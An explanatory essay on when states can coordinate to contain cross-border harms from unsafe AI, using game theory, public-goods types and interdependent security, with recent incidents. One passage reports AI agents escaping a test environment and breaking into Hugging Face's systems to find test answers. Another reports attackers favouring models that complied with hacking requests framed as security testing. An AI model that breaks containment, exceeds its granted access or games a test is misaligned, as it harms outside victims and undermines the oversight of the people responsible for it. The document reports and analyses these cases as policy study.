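# When can states coordinate to contain cross-border harms from unsafe AI systems?

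## How does an unsafe AI system in one state harm others, and why is that hard for states to prevent?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm far from where it was built. The most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier AI, come from a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, but people in nearly every country use them, either over the internet or by running copies on their own machines. A system is unsafe if its developer cannot reliably keep it from doing serious damage, whether or not a user asks for it. Each government can make rules only for developers on its own territory, and there is no world government to make rules for all of them. Air pollution that drifts across a border and fallout from a reactor accident pose a similar problem, and economists and political scientists apply to AI the theory they developed for such cases and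 for arms races.

### Routes across a border

An unsafe AI system can spread across borders most simply when its developer publishes its weights, or parameters, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it and alter it, including whatever makes it refuse dangerous requests, and nobody can recall it. A company that keeps its weights secret and rents out access can at least close an abuser's account.

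Tools built around the models spread in the same way. Artex, a free program that lets AI models plan and carry out break-ins to computer networks, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that its developer, a Chinese security engineer named Li Puhua, denied responsibility for the crimes others committed with it and took the code down in October. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still circulating in November. Many of the victims were in other countries, including financial firms in South Korea and Japan. The South Korean campaign alone exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. Artex works with almost any model,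 including American ones, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models because these were capable and cheap and showed no observable resistance to requests presented as security testing.

On 22 October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, detected an attack that its spokesman later called an "AI-generated cyber campaign". It disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days, according to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. The Commission did not name the tool, but Politico reported that the EU's cyber-response team had identified it as Artex. A month later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine ready-made hacking frameworks with "cheap,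 capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice of 5 December that uses "Super Intelligence" to mean tools like Artex, describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide.

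The NCSC added, however, that the attackers exploited no new kind of weakness and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The recorded harm is mostly familiar crime done faster and more cheaply, and a state can still do a good deal about it at home.

An AI system can also attack others when nobody intends it to. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a public library of AI models and datasets. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to the test and had no malicious purpose. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported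 unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services, which it did not name. A customer of the cloud company Modal Labs was also affected.

The details that OpenAI and Hugging Face released in July do not establish that this incident had a victim abroad. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, but its headquarters are in New York, so the main victim and the developer are both American. However, nothing that happened depended on the two companies being in the same country. Reuters reports that OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, and a developer that does not know what its agents are doing cannot keep them within a country's borders.

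The incident also shows that open weights can help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Publishing weights in one state brings benefits as well as harms to others, so a state that asks another to stop publication is also asking it to end those benefits.

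When organisations share infrastructure, one failure can affect many of them. In November 2026 hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a website-optimisation service, to put malicious code on sites belonging to at least 178 organisations, according to Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*. Nobody has tied that attack to AI, but an Artex attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations further down the chain. An AI system that made a bad mistake inside such a supplier could affect as many. That kind of accident is still only a fear. A run of outages hit American banks, air traffic and office software in the same month, but as of 17 November officials had linked none of them to AI.

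Biological weapons and loss of control could do the most harm but are the least documented. In their survey *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that AI could help design new pathogens and let one determined person do what once took a team of experts. Infectious diseases spread across borders on their own, and the 1918 influenza, one of their comparisons, killed between 50 and 100 million people. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The July agents fell well short of that, since the intrusion ended within days and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased prototype involved. The argument for worrying in advance is that, as Grey and Segerie point out, humanity would have no chance to learn from an existential catastrophe and try again.

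### Externalities, free-riding and the missing enforcer

In all of these cases, part of the harm falls on people other than the developer, often in other countries. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose action caused it. Suppose that releasing a powerful model early is worth 10 to the developer's home state, and that the expected damage is 3 at home and 12 abroad. The government compares 10 with 3 and allows the release, but the total expected damage is 15, so a government that counted the losses abroad would stop it. A government can make this mistake without being reckless or hostile if it considers only its own citizens.

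Restraint has the opposite defect, in that its benefits leak abroad. Imagine ten states, each of which can slow down dangerous development at a cost of 3 to itself, and let each state's restraint be worth 1 to every one of the ten. If all of them hold back, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. If none does, each gets 0. But a state that drops out while the other nine carry on gets 9, because it keeps the benefit of their restraint and saves the cost of its own. This is free-riding. Every state faces the same sum, whatever the others do, so all ten drop out and land on 0. (The example assumes that efforts simply add up, which is wrong for weakest-link goods, where the least careful state sets the level of safety for everyone.)

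Within a country, the usual remedy for such harms is a government that taxes, licenses or forbids the activity causing them. No authority above states can do the same between countries. South Korea could not order a Chinese engineer to withhold Artex, and an order would have achieved little once copies were in circulation. Political scientists call this lack of a higher authority "anarchy", which does not imply disorder. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recalls Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that states can go on arming against each other even when all of them prefer peace, because anarchy makes it hard for them to promise cooperation credibly.

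States are left with persuasion, exchange and threats. For example, the United States wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks with China in September 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Any agreement from such talks has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and comply without an outside enforcer.

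### Four games

Whether such an agreement is possible depends on what each state would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent this in a small table. Two states each choose either to pause, halting capability development while safety work continues, or to race, developing at full speed. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles exchanged.

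| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state pauses** | C (mutual cooperation) | S (cooperating alone) |
| **This state races** | T (defecting alone) | R (mutual racing) |

Many textbooks use R for the reward for mutual cooperation and P for the payoff from mutual defection, so readers who consult the literature should check what each letter means.

If its rival pauses, a state gets T from racing and C from pausing. If its rival races, the state gets R from racing and S from pausing. Either payoff can be larger in each case, so there are four possible games. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real states.

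| Game | T | C | R | S | What a state should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race, whatever the other does |
| Assurance | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Pause if the other is likely enough to pause |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Pause if the other is likely enough to race |
| Harmony | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Pause, whatever the other does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so it is the dominant strategy. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain its rival would pause would still race.

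Exchange the values of T and C and the situation is quite different. Racing alone now pays less than pausing together, perhaps because the state that races is the first victim of its own unsafe system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, uses the same values in its table: 5 each for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race, and expectations decide between them. Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that the other will pause. Pausing brings 5p on average. Racing brings 3p + (1 − p). Pausing is at least as good when

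5p ≥ 3p + (1 − p), that is, when p ≥ 1/3.

A state that sees a one-half chance that its rival will pause should pause too, because its expected payoff is 2.5 from pausing and 2 from racing. At a one-quarter chance it should race, for 1.5 against 1.25, even though it would much prefer that both paused. In general, a state should pause if the chance is above (R − S)/(R − S + C − T), where C is its payoff if both pause, R if both race, S if it pauses alone and T if it races alone. This threshold rises as being left behind gets worse. If pausing alone is worth −5 instead of 0, the state needs to be 75 per cent sure that its rival will pause. Evidence about the rival's intentions is therefore valuable in an assurance game, unlike in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does.

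Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers steer at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Mutual racing is the worst result, so a state that is sure its rival will race does better to pause, for a payoff of 1, than to race, for a payoff of 0. If it expects the rival to pause, it prefers to race, for a payoff of 5. The threshold is again one third, but the rule is reversed, so a state should pause only if p, the probability that its rival pauses, is at most 1/3. In the stable outcomes, one state races and the other gives way. Each state therefore has a reason to commit to racing first, for instance by making its programme look impossible to stop, and the risk is that both do so.

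In Harmony, states don't need a treaty because each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. This might be the case if most of the damage from racing fell on the state that raced and neither state could gain much by it. In deadlock, a worse case not shown in the table, both states prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause, so neither would benefit from an agreement to pause.

Researchers disagree about which strategic game AI resembles. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

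### Playing more than once

States interact repeatedly, so each can watch what the other does this year and respond next year. This changes the incentives even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard argument, each state pauses but threatens to race forever if the other ever fails to pause.

How well this works depends on how much the future counts. Let the discount factor, written δ, be today's value of one unit of payoff in the next period; it lies between 0 and 1, and a patient state has a high one. Pausing for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A state that breaks the agreement gets T once and R in every later period, which adds up to T + δR/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

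δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is the best payoff minus the punishment payoff. With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the condition is δ ≥ 2/4, or one half. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and cheating 9. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the pause collapses. The threat is believable in this game because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so the injured state has no reason to stop racing on its own. Permanent mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

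Game theorists call general versions of this result the folk theorem. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, these versions require players to be patient enough and to detect and punish each other's breaches well enough. The paper treats lasting cooperation in AI development as a hypothesis and leaves open the problem of false alarms, in which a state punishes a breach that never happened.

Cooperation requires more patience when breaches are detected slowly. If a breach stays hidden for two periods, the cheating state collects T twice before the punishment starts, and the condition tightens from δ ≥ 1/2 to δ² ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.71. Patience depends partly on politics, since a government that expects to lose office soon may care little about a punishment that falls on its successor.

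AI puts the most strain on the requirement that states have a future in which to punish cheating. Suppose that in every period there is a 40 per cent chance that some catastrophe ends the game, whatever the two states do. A discount factor of 0.8 then falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just too low to sustain the pause. A danger that comes only from racing makes cheating less attractive to a state that believes in the danger, but it also weakens the threat of punishment. A state that responds to a breach by racing for ever runs the risk that the pause is meant to avoid. If mutual racing is worse for that state than pausing alone, as in the game of chicken, its rival may reasonably doubt that it would carry out the threat.

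Cooperation is still harder to sustain when cheating can secure a decisive lead. The calculation above assumes that the cheating state's payoff falls to R = 1 once the other side responds. If one secret advance instead secures it a payoff of 4 in every later period, cheating yields 5 now and 4 forever after, while cooperating yields 3 forever, so cheating is better at any discount factor. To prevent this, the other state must be able to respond while its response can still change the outcome. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds on this point with a model of a pause between a leading state and a follower. In the model, the two can sustain cooperation at the start of the pause only if the time left to respond to a secret breakout is at least as long as a critical window.

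## Does safety depend on the most careful state, the least careful or all together?

Free-riding ruined restraint among the ten states in the earlier example because the shared benefit depended on the sum of their efforts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this usual rule with two others that a shared benefit can also follow. Under the weakest-link rule, a community gets only as much as its least generous member provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets whatever the greatest single effort achieves, as when anybody might win one overwhelmingly important prize for everybody.

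Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the efforts of the separate states, and X the safety that all of them get.

| Type of good | Formula | X if efforts are 2, 3 and 7 | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 2 | Match the lowest effort, since anything above it is wasted |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 7 | Leave it to the strongest |
| Total-effort | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | 12 | Free-ride on the rest |

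Suppose that each of the ten states gives up 3 by holding back, and gets the full benefit of 10 only if all of them do. If the other nine hold back, a state that drops out saves 3 but loses 10, so each state will hold back if it expects the others to. This is a fragile assurance game, because a state should hold back only if it sees at least a 30 per cent chance that all nine others will. If it treats their choices as independent, it has to be about 87.5 per cent sure of each one. At 80 per cent each, the chance that all nine hold back is only 13 per cent.

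Now suppose that one state's effort is enough to give each of the ten states the benefit of 10. A state would give up 3 to gain 10, but each would rather wait for another to act, which makes this a game of chicken. If the effort means giving up 12, no state will make it alone, although the ten would gain 100 between them.

Hirshleifer concluded that communities underprovide weakest-link goods less severely than ordinary total-effort goods, and best-shot goods more severely. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this. However, the players moved in sequence, so later players could see earlier contributions before choosing their own, which states can't do when others develop AI in secret.

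Few real goods depend only on the smallest or the largest contribution. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, analyse "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still add something, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest counts most but the second largest still helps. Polio vaccines are an example of a better-shot good, since the world gained from having both Salk's and Sabin's.

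The looser version can remove the incentive to match another country's effort. In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link examples, each unit of effort costs its supplier 2. If two countries supply two units each, both get a benefit of 8 and keep 4 after costs. But if one cuts back to one unit, its benefit falls only to 6.5 and it keeps 4.5. The only stable outcomes (setting aside random choices) have one country supplying a single unit, for a net gain of 1, while the other supplies nothing and gets 3. The second country already benefits from the first unit, and matching it would add less benefit than it costs.

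### Smallpox, asteroids and the careless state

The economist Scott Barrett applied these types to global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it paid for them, and which one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. According to Anomaly's (2009) review, Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) arranges these goods from those a single country can supply to those that need every country. Deflecting an asteroid is at the single-country end, and Barrett argues in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* that it would be worthwhile for one country to do this alone.

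Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good. It depended on the country that did least, because the disease had to be eliminated everywhere. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett estimates that eradication had a one-time extra cost of about $100 million and a benefit of about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed, because some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease and rich ones gave little beyond their compulsory contributions. When a country lacks the means to do its part, the others have a selfish reason to pay for it. Barrett also counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good. He expects countries to underspend on preventing an attack and stockpile vaccines instead, because none can rely on all the others to prevent one.

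The danger from several AI programmes at once follows none of the three formulas exactly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three states carry yearly chances of 1, 1 and 10 per cent of causing a global catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The world gets through the year only if all three avoid disaster:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.882

The combined risk is therefore 11.8 per cent. It falls to 10.9 per cent if the two careful states halve their risks, and to 6.9 per cent if the third state halves its own. If the careful states eliminated their own risks, the combined risk would still be 10 per cent.

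The three states' risks add up to 12 per cent, barely more than the true combined risk, so this case is much closer to a sum than to the weakest-link good it resembles. Removing one percentage point of risk lowers the total by about 0.98 points if the risky state does it and by about 0.89 if a careful one does. The risky state matters so much mainly because it has so much risk left to remove. It may also be able to reduce its risk cheaply, since the first precautions tend to cost least. If so, the careful states might do better to pay for its precautions than to refine their own.

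### When others' carelessness makes care less worthwhile

Cutting a careful state's risk by one percentage point prevents fewer catastrophes than the same cut in a risky state's, because some of the catastrophes it prevents would have happened anyway, through someone else. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) builds a theory on this effect, using airline baggage as its main case. An airline that screens only the bags it checks in itself is still exposed to bags transferred from its partners. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

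Take two airlines. Let p be the chance that an airline which doesn't screen loses a plane to a bag it checked in itself, q the chance that a bag from a careless partner destroys its plane, L the loss and c the cost of screening. If the partner screens, screening saves pL. If the partner doesn't, it saves only

pL(1 − q),

because with probability q the plane is lost regardless. Kunreuther and Heal set p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. Screening is then worth 200 beside a careful partner and 180 beside a careless one, so each airline screens if the other does and not otherwise. Both are better off screening, at a cost of 185 each, than going without, at an expected cost of 280. An airline should screen if it thinks its partner at least 25 per cent likely to.

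The airlines' incentives to screen depend on what screening costs. Below 180, each airline screens regardless of what the other does. Between 180 and 200, they are in an assurance game, in which each does best to screen only if the other does. Between 200 and 280, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither has an incentive to screen, though both would be better off if both did.

Adding more airlines changes the incentive to invest in security little, because a bomb explodes only once. A computer virus can damage every machine it reaches, so each unprotected machine on a network weakens the incentive to protect the others. If k other machines are unprotected, protecting one's own is worth pL(1 − q)ᵏ. With the same numbers, this is about 77 when k is nine, and it approaches zero as k grows. A dangerous model or hacking tool that anyone can copy is more like the virus than the bomb.

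The same logic can run in reverse, which Kunreuther and Heal call tipping. Suppose protection costs 120 on a network of ten machines. It is worth only 118 to an owner with five careless neighbours, who won't pay for it, but 131 to an owner with four, who will. So if five owners commit themselves, the other five follow, and from then on all ten want to stay protected. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, worked out conditions for tipping and showed that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest.

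For AI, this means a few states could start a general move towards precaution without waiting for the rest, but only if each state wants to be careful once the others are. In the network example, if protection costs more than 200, the last owner will refuse to pay even when the other nine have paid. An agreement then has to overcome free-riding, as most environmental treaties do.

Within a country, a government could close the gap with a small fine. If screening costs each of two airlines 185, a fine of just over 5 for not screening makes it worthwhile whatever the other airline does. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that careful airlines could refuse bags transferred from careless ones, which requires no government. States might be able to do something similar.

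### Sorting the problems of AI

Keeping dangerous weights out of circulation is close to a weakest-link problem. Publishing a model once is enough to make it available everywhere, and people who want to misuse AI look for the least guarded system, as the attackers using Artex did. The fit is not exact, because most states have no developer able to build such a model, so the outcome does not depend on them. Delay also helps, since defenders can use the extra months even if somebody eventually publishes. The incentive to match the least careful state can work against safety, because once one state has allowed a dangerous model out, others gain little by withholding a similar one.

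A reliable method of alignment, or making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, looks like a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds it and publishes it, the rest don't need to find it again. Barrett argues that a country will supply such a good if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as he thinks it did for the United States and the polio vaccine. A state that leads in AI and fears its own systems may well meet that condition. However, a discovery protects nobody until developers use it. If the method is slow or expensive to apply, one careless developer can still cause the catastrophe, as in the three-state example. Other developers might also not get the method in time. "Better-shot" is probably a more accurate label than "best-shot", because a second laboratory's work has some value, if only as a check on the first.

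The accumulated hazard from many developers, each with a small chance of disaster, is nearly a total-effort problem, as the three-state arithmetic shows. Each developer's precautions reduce the total risk to everyone by about as much as they reduce that developer's own chance of disaster, so each government is tempted to free-ride on the others. An agreement can leave out a few small programmes and still provide most of the safety, but it provides very little if it leaves out the most dangerous one.

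A bank that repairs its software against attacks gets most of the benefit itself, so its government needs no treaty to encourage the repair. Some of the benefit spills over to others, as the attack through ConnectWise's customers suggests, which is why Arce and Sandler class protection against computer viruses as a weaker-link good. Defence can also shift harm onto others. In Kunreuther and Heal's example of n identical houses and one burglar, a visible alarm on one house raises the chance of a burglary at each of the others from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). A state that hardens its own networks may likewise divert attackers to other states.

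### Is AI safety a global public good?

Several international statements have called AI safety a global public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford and Chinese universities, test this claim against the two parts of the definition. A low risk of catastrophe easily meets both, because no country can be excluded from the benefit and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

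Unlike safety itself, the chips, research money and skilled people needed to achieve it are scarce, and whoever has them can keep others from using them. Sharing knowledge does not use it up, but its owner can keep it secret, at least for a time, which makes it what economists call a club good.

The most serious difficulty Blomquist and colleagues raise is what they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods of interpretability, which is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, could help people both supervise AI systems and build stronger ones. The same goes for work that makes models more reliable. A state that gives such research to a rival lowers the chance of an accident but also strengthens a competitor, and if it fears the competitor more than the accident, it will keep the research to itself. Ordinary public goods are undersupplied because nobody wants to pay for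 them, whereas this research might go unshared even after somebody has paid for it.

Blomquist and colleagues think that some safety work can be separated from capability, including incident response procedures, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. They also list frameworks for evaluating models as separable, except where these need sophisticated AI reasoning, in which case they list them as entangled with capability. Rivals could still share a fair amount without giving up much strategic advantage, but the entangled work includes alignment research, the best candidate for a best-shot good.

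Another objection is political, and Blomquist and colleagues raise it themselves. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may escape blame. The three-state example supports this objection, since nearly all the useful reduction there has to come from one state. They add that poorer countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to development. The same complaint in climate talks led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the task but not equally.

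The label can also be applied too broadly. Anomaly objects that Barrett applies it to outcomes that some people don't want, such as a ban on genetic enhancement. By that standard, preventing an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI qualifies, because practically every government would want it, but rules about what an AI system may say on politics or religion do not. A government that calls both "AI safety" makes it harder to reach agreement on preventing these disasters.

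## When do one state's own safety measures fail to protect it?

A state's own precautions do not remove the risk from other states, as in the three-state example. Strict domestic rules can also push dangerous work into countries with laxer rules. And a state that slows its own developers may lose its technological lead to a rival that does not slow its own.

Domestic rules can leave much of the risk from open-weight models in place. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly does not cover open models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). A ban could have stopped American developers from publishing weights, but the strongest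 open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best American open-weight model trailed it by about three months.

### How long a lead lasts

A leading state might hope to pause for safety work and restart before anyone overtakes it. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how long that pause could last. In the model, the follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the frontier. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

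If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG. Starting from G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ,

and it reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the rate at which diffusion closes the gap when the leader halts, divided by the rate at which the follower's own research closes it. Suppose the gap is one unit, and each month the follower's own research closes 0.034 units and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of what remains. The follower begins by gaining 0.167 units a month. If all of that came from its own research, it would keep that speed and reach the frontier in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. Here u is about 3.9, so catching up takes ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months.

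A leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. At a steady speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ. In the example, a leader that halves its speed from 0.167 to 0.083 keeps a gap of about 0.37 units. The follower never overtakes it, but if the leader then halted, the follower could catch up sooner than before, in just under seven months. If the leader's speed drops below 0.034, about a fifth of its original speed, the follower will eventually pass it unless the leader finishes first.

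The paper's full model adds growing compute, and research that speeds up as AI models improve. It covers the period between an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, which implies that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Because so little comes from the follower's own research, the leader can stay ahead by using about 0.86 per cent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

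None of these numbers was measured in a real country. Four are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time, the 18 months that the period lasts at full speed, and the 75 per cent chance that the leader causes a catastrophe during it. The paper assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. The 81 per cent is the value that makes the model fit these inputs, and it could easily be different. With a 12-month catch-up time, the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

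### When caution at home raises the risk abroad

The same model gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe when the leader restrains itself and the follower keeps racing. That chance depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, for example through what the paper calls a defensive intervention. The second and third columns below show the chance if it can, and the last shows the chance if both programmes run to completion.

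| Leader's policy | Global chance of catastrophe (%) | Part caused by the follower (points) | Global chance if both run to completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80 | 13 | 99 |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29 | 10 | 94 |
| Pause for 12 months and serve customers only | 71 | 18 | 96 |
| Spend 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41 | 31 | 86 |
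| Cap the monthly risk | 97 | 47 | 99 |
| Use only older models in research | 87 | 36 | 97 |

A leading state can cap its monthly risk by slowing development just enough to keep the danger at a set level and moving the freed compute into safety research. Without a follower, this cap would lower the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and a rule that researchers may use only older models would lower it to 68 per cent. But when a follower is racing, both rules make the global risk higher than if both states raced. They slow the leader late in the period, when AI systems are most dangerous, so the follower can catch up, using systems that are just as capable but less well understood.

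A pause at the start does much better, because the leader spends the extra months at a low level of capability and keeps the safety knowledge it gains. The benefit comes from the safety research, so a leader that stops safety research as well as capabilities research and gives all its compute to customers loses its lead and barely lowers the risk.

The finding that the cap and the older-models rule backfire depends on the assumption that the first programme to finish ends the danger. If both programmes run to completion, the two measures are no worse than a race. The case for a unilateral pause depends on the same assumption, because without it a year's pause by the leader lowers the global chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent.

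A foreign rival also limits how far a government can restrain its own laboratories without losing its lead. With no rival, the paper's best policy for the leader's laboratories puts 0.06 per cent of compute into capability research and leaves a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. With a rival, the same policy lets the follower overtake after about 14 months. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5 per cent. Even assuming that the first to finish ends the danger, this leaves a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe worldwide, more than half of it from the follower.

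### Rules that companies can avoid

A domestic rule can fail because developers leave, even if no rival catches up. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe this as a game with three steps. First, a government regulates what companies do on its territory. The companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still serving customers in the first one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. Moving to escape a rule is called regulatory arbitrage.

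A company that depends on large physical assets will find it difficult to evade a state's rules, because the government can seize those assets, but a company that sells a digital service can do so much more easily. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright law's fair-use defence. It then offered the service in Europe without incurring liability there for the scanning. An AI developer could similarly train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. Data centres are harder to move than the service, but a company can build its next one elsewhere.

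When several governments set their own rules, companies can share the gains from arbitrage with the country that takes them in. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. In a shorter article, Lancieri and colleagues describe the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States.

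These examples show that arbitrage happens, but not how often. Lancieri and colleagues think it is relatively rare, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws abroad. For example, after a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to providers outside the EU if their systems affect the EU market.

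A strict rule can spread without any other government adopting it. Under the "Brussels effect", a company that wants to sell in a large, strictly regulated market finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than several versions. After the EU required USB-C connectors, Apple put them on iPhones everywhere, starting with the iPhone 15. If AI safety worked the same way, one large market could protect everyone by regulating itself.

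Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI rules will spread abroad as its charger rule did. No other government cared much about keeping Apple's old connector, but many regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security and will not let a foreign regulator decide how their companies build it. Apple and Meta have also held back AI models from Europe because of regulatory uncertainty. Lancieri and colleagues expect a fragmented world with occasional cooperation, mostly within blocs of friendly countries. They say a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity could change this by justifying safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

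The Brussels effect works on companies that want access to the European market, and withdrawing a product protects consumers only from that product. Neither stops someone abroad from using an open-weight model to attack a European hospital, because the attacker doesn't need to sell anything in Europe.

### How far behind are the followers?

How much time a leading state has depends partly on the size of its lead. Raschka measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well as a given open-weight model on a general index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier flagship models that Raschka lists were between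 two and six months behind at release.

The research group Epoch AI gets similar results with its own index. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, lagged behind by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

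Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability, and hacking matters more for cross-border harm. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks.

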